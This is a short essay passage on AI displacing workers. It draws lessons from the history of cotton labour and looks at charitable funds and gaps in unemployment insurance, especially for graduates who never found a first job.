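The history of cotton better supports Sperling's reason for preferring jobs. In the 1940s, employers' competition for workers helped the people who left the fields more than any programme designed for them, although it took a world war to create that competition. Nobody has shown that a government can produce the same demand for labour in peacetime while AI is reducing it.

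Charities have begun to do what the Rusts hoped their Foundation would do. A bipartisan nonprofit launched in June 2026 to help Americans who lose work to AI, according to ABC News' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026), and OpenAI has a $50 million People-First AI Fund. Neither replaces insurance, which pays people who qualify without a donor having to choose them.

Unemployment insurance still leaves some people out, as the Social Security Act left out the cotton workers. Americans generally qualify for unemployment pay only after earning wages for some months. If the Burning Glass researchers are right that companies are cutting back by not hiring, many of the people who lose most from AI will be graduates who cannot claim because they never got a first job.
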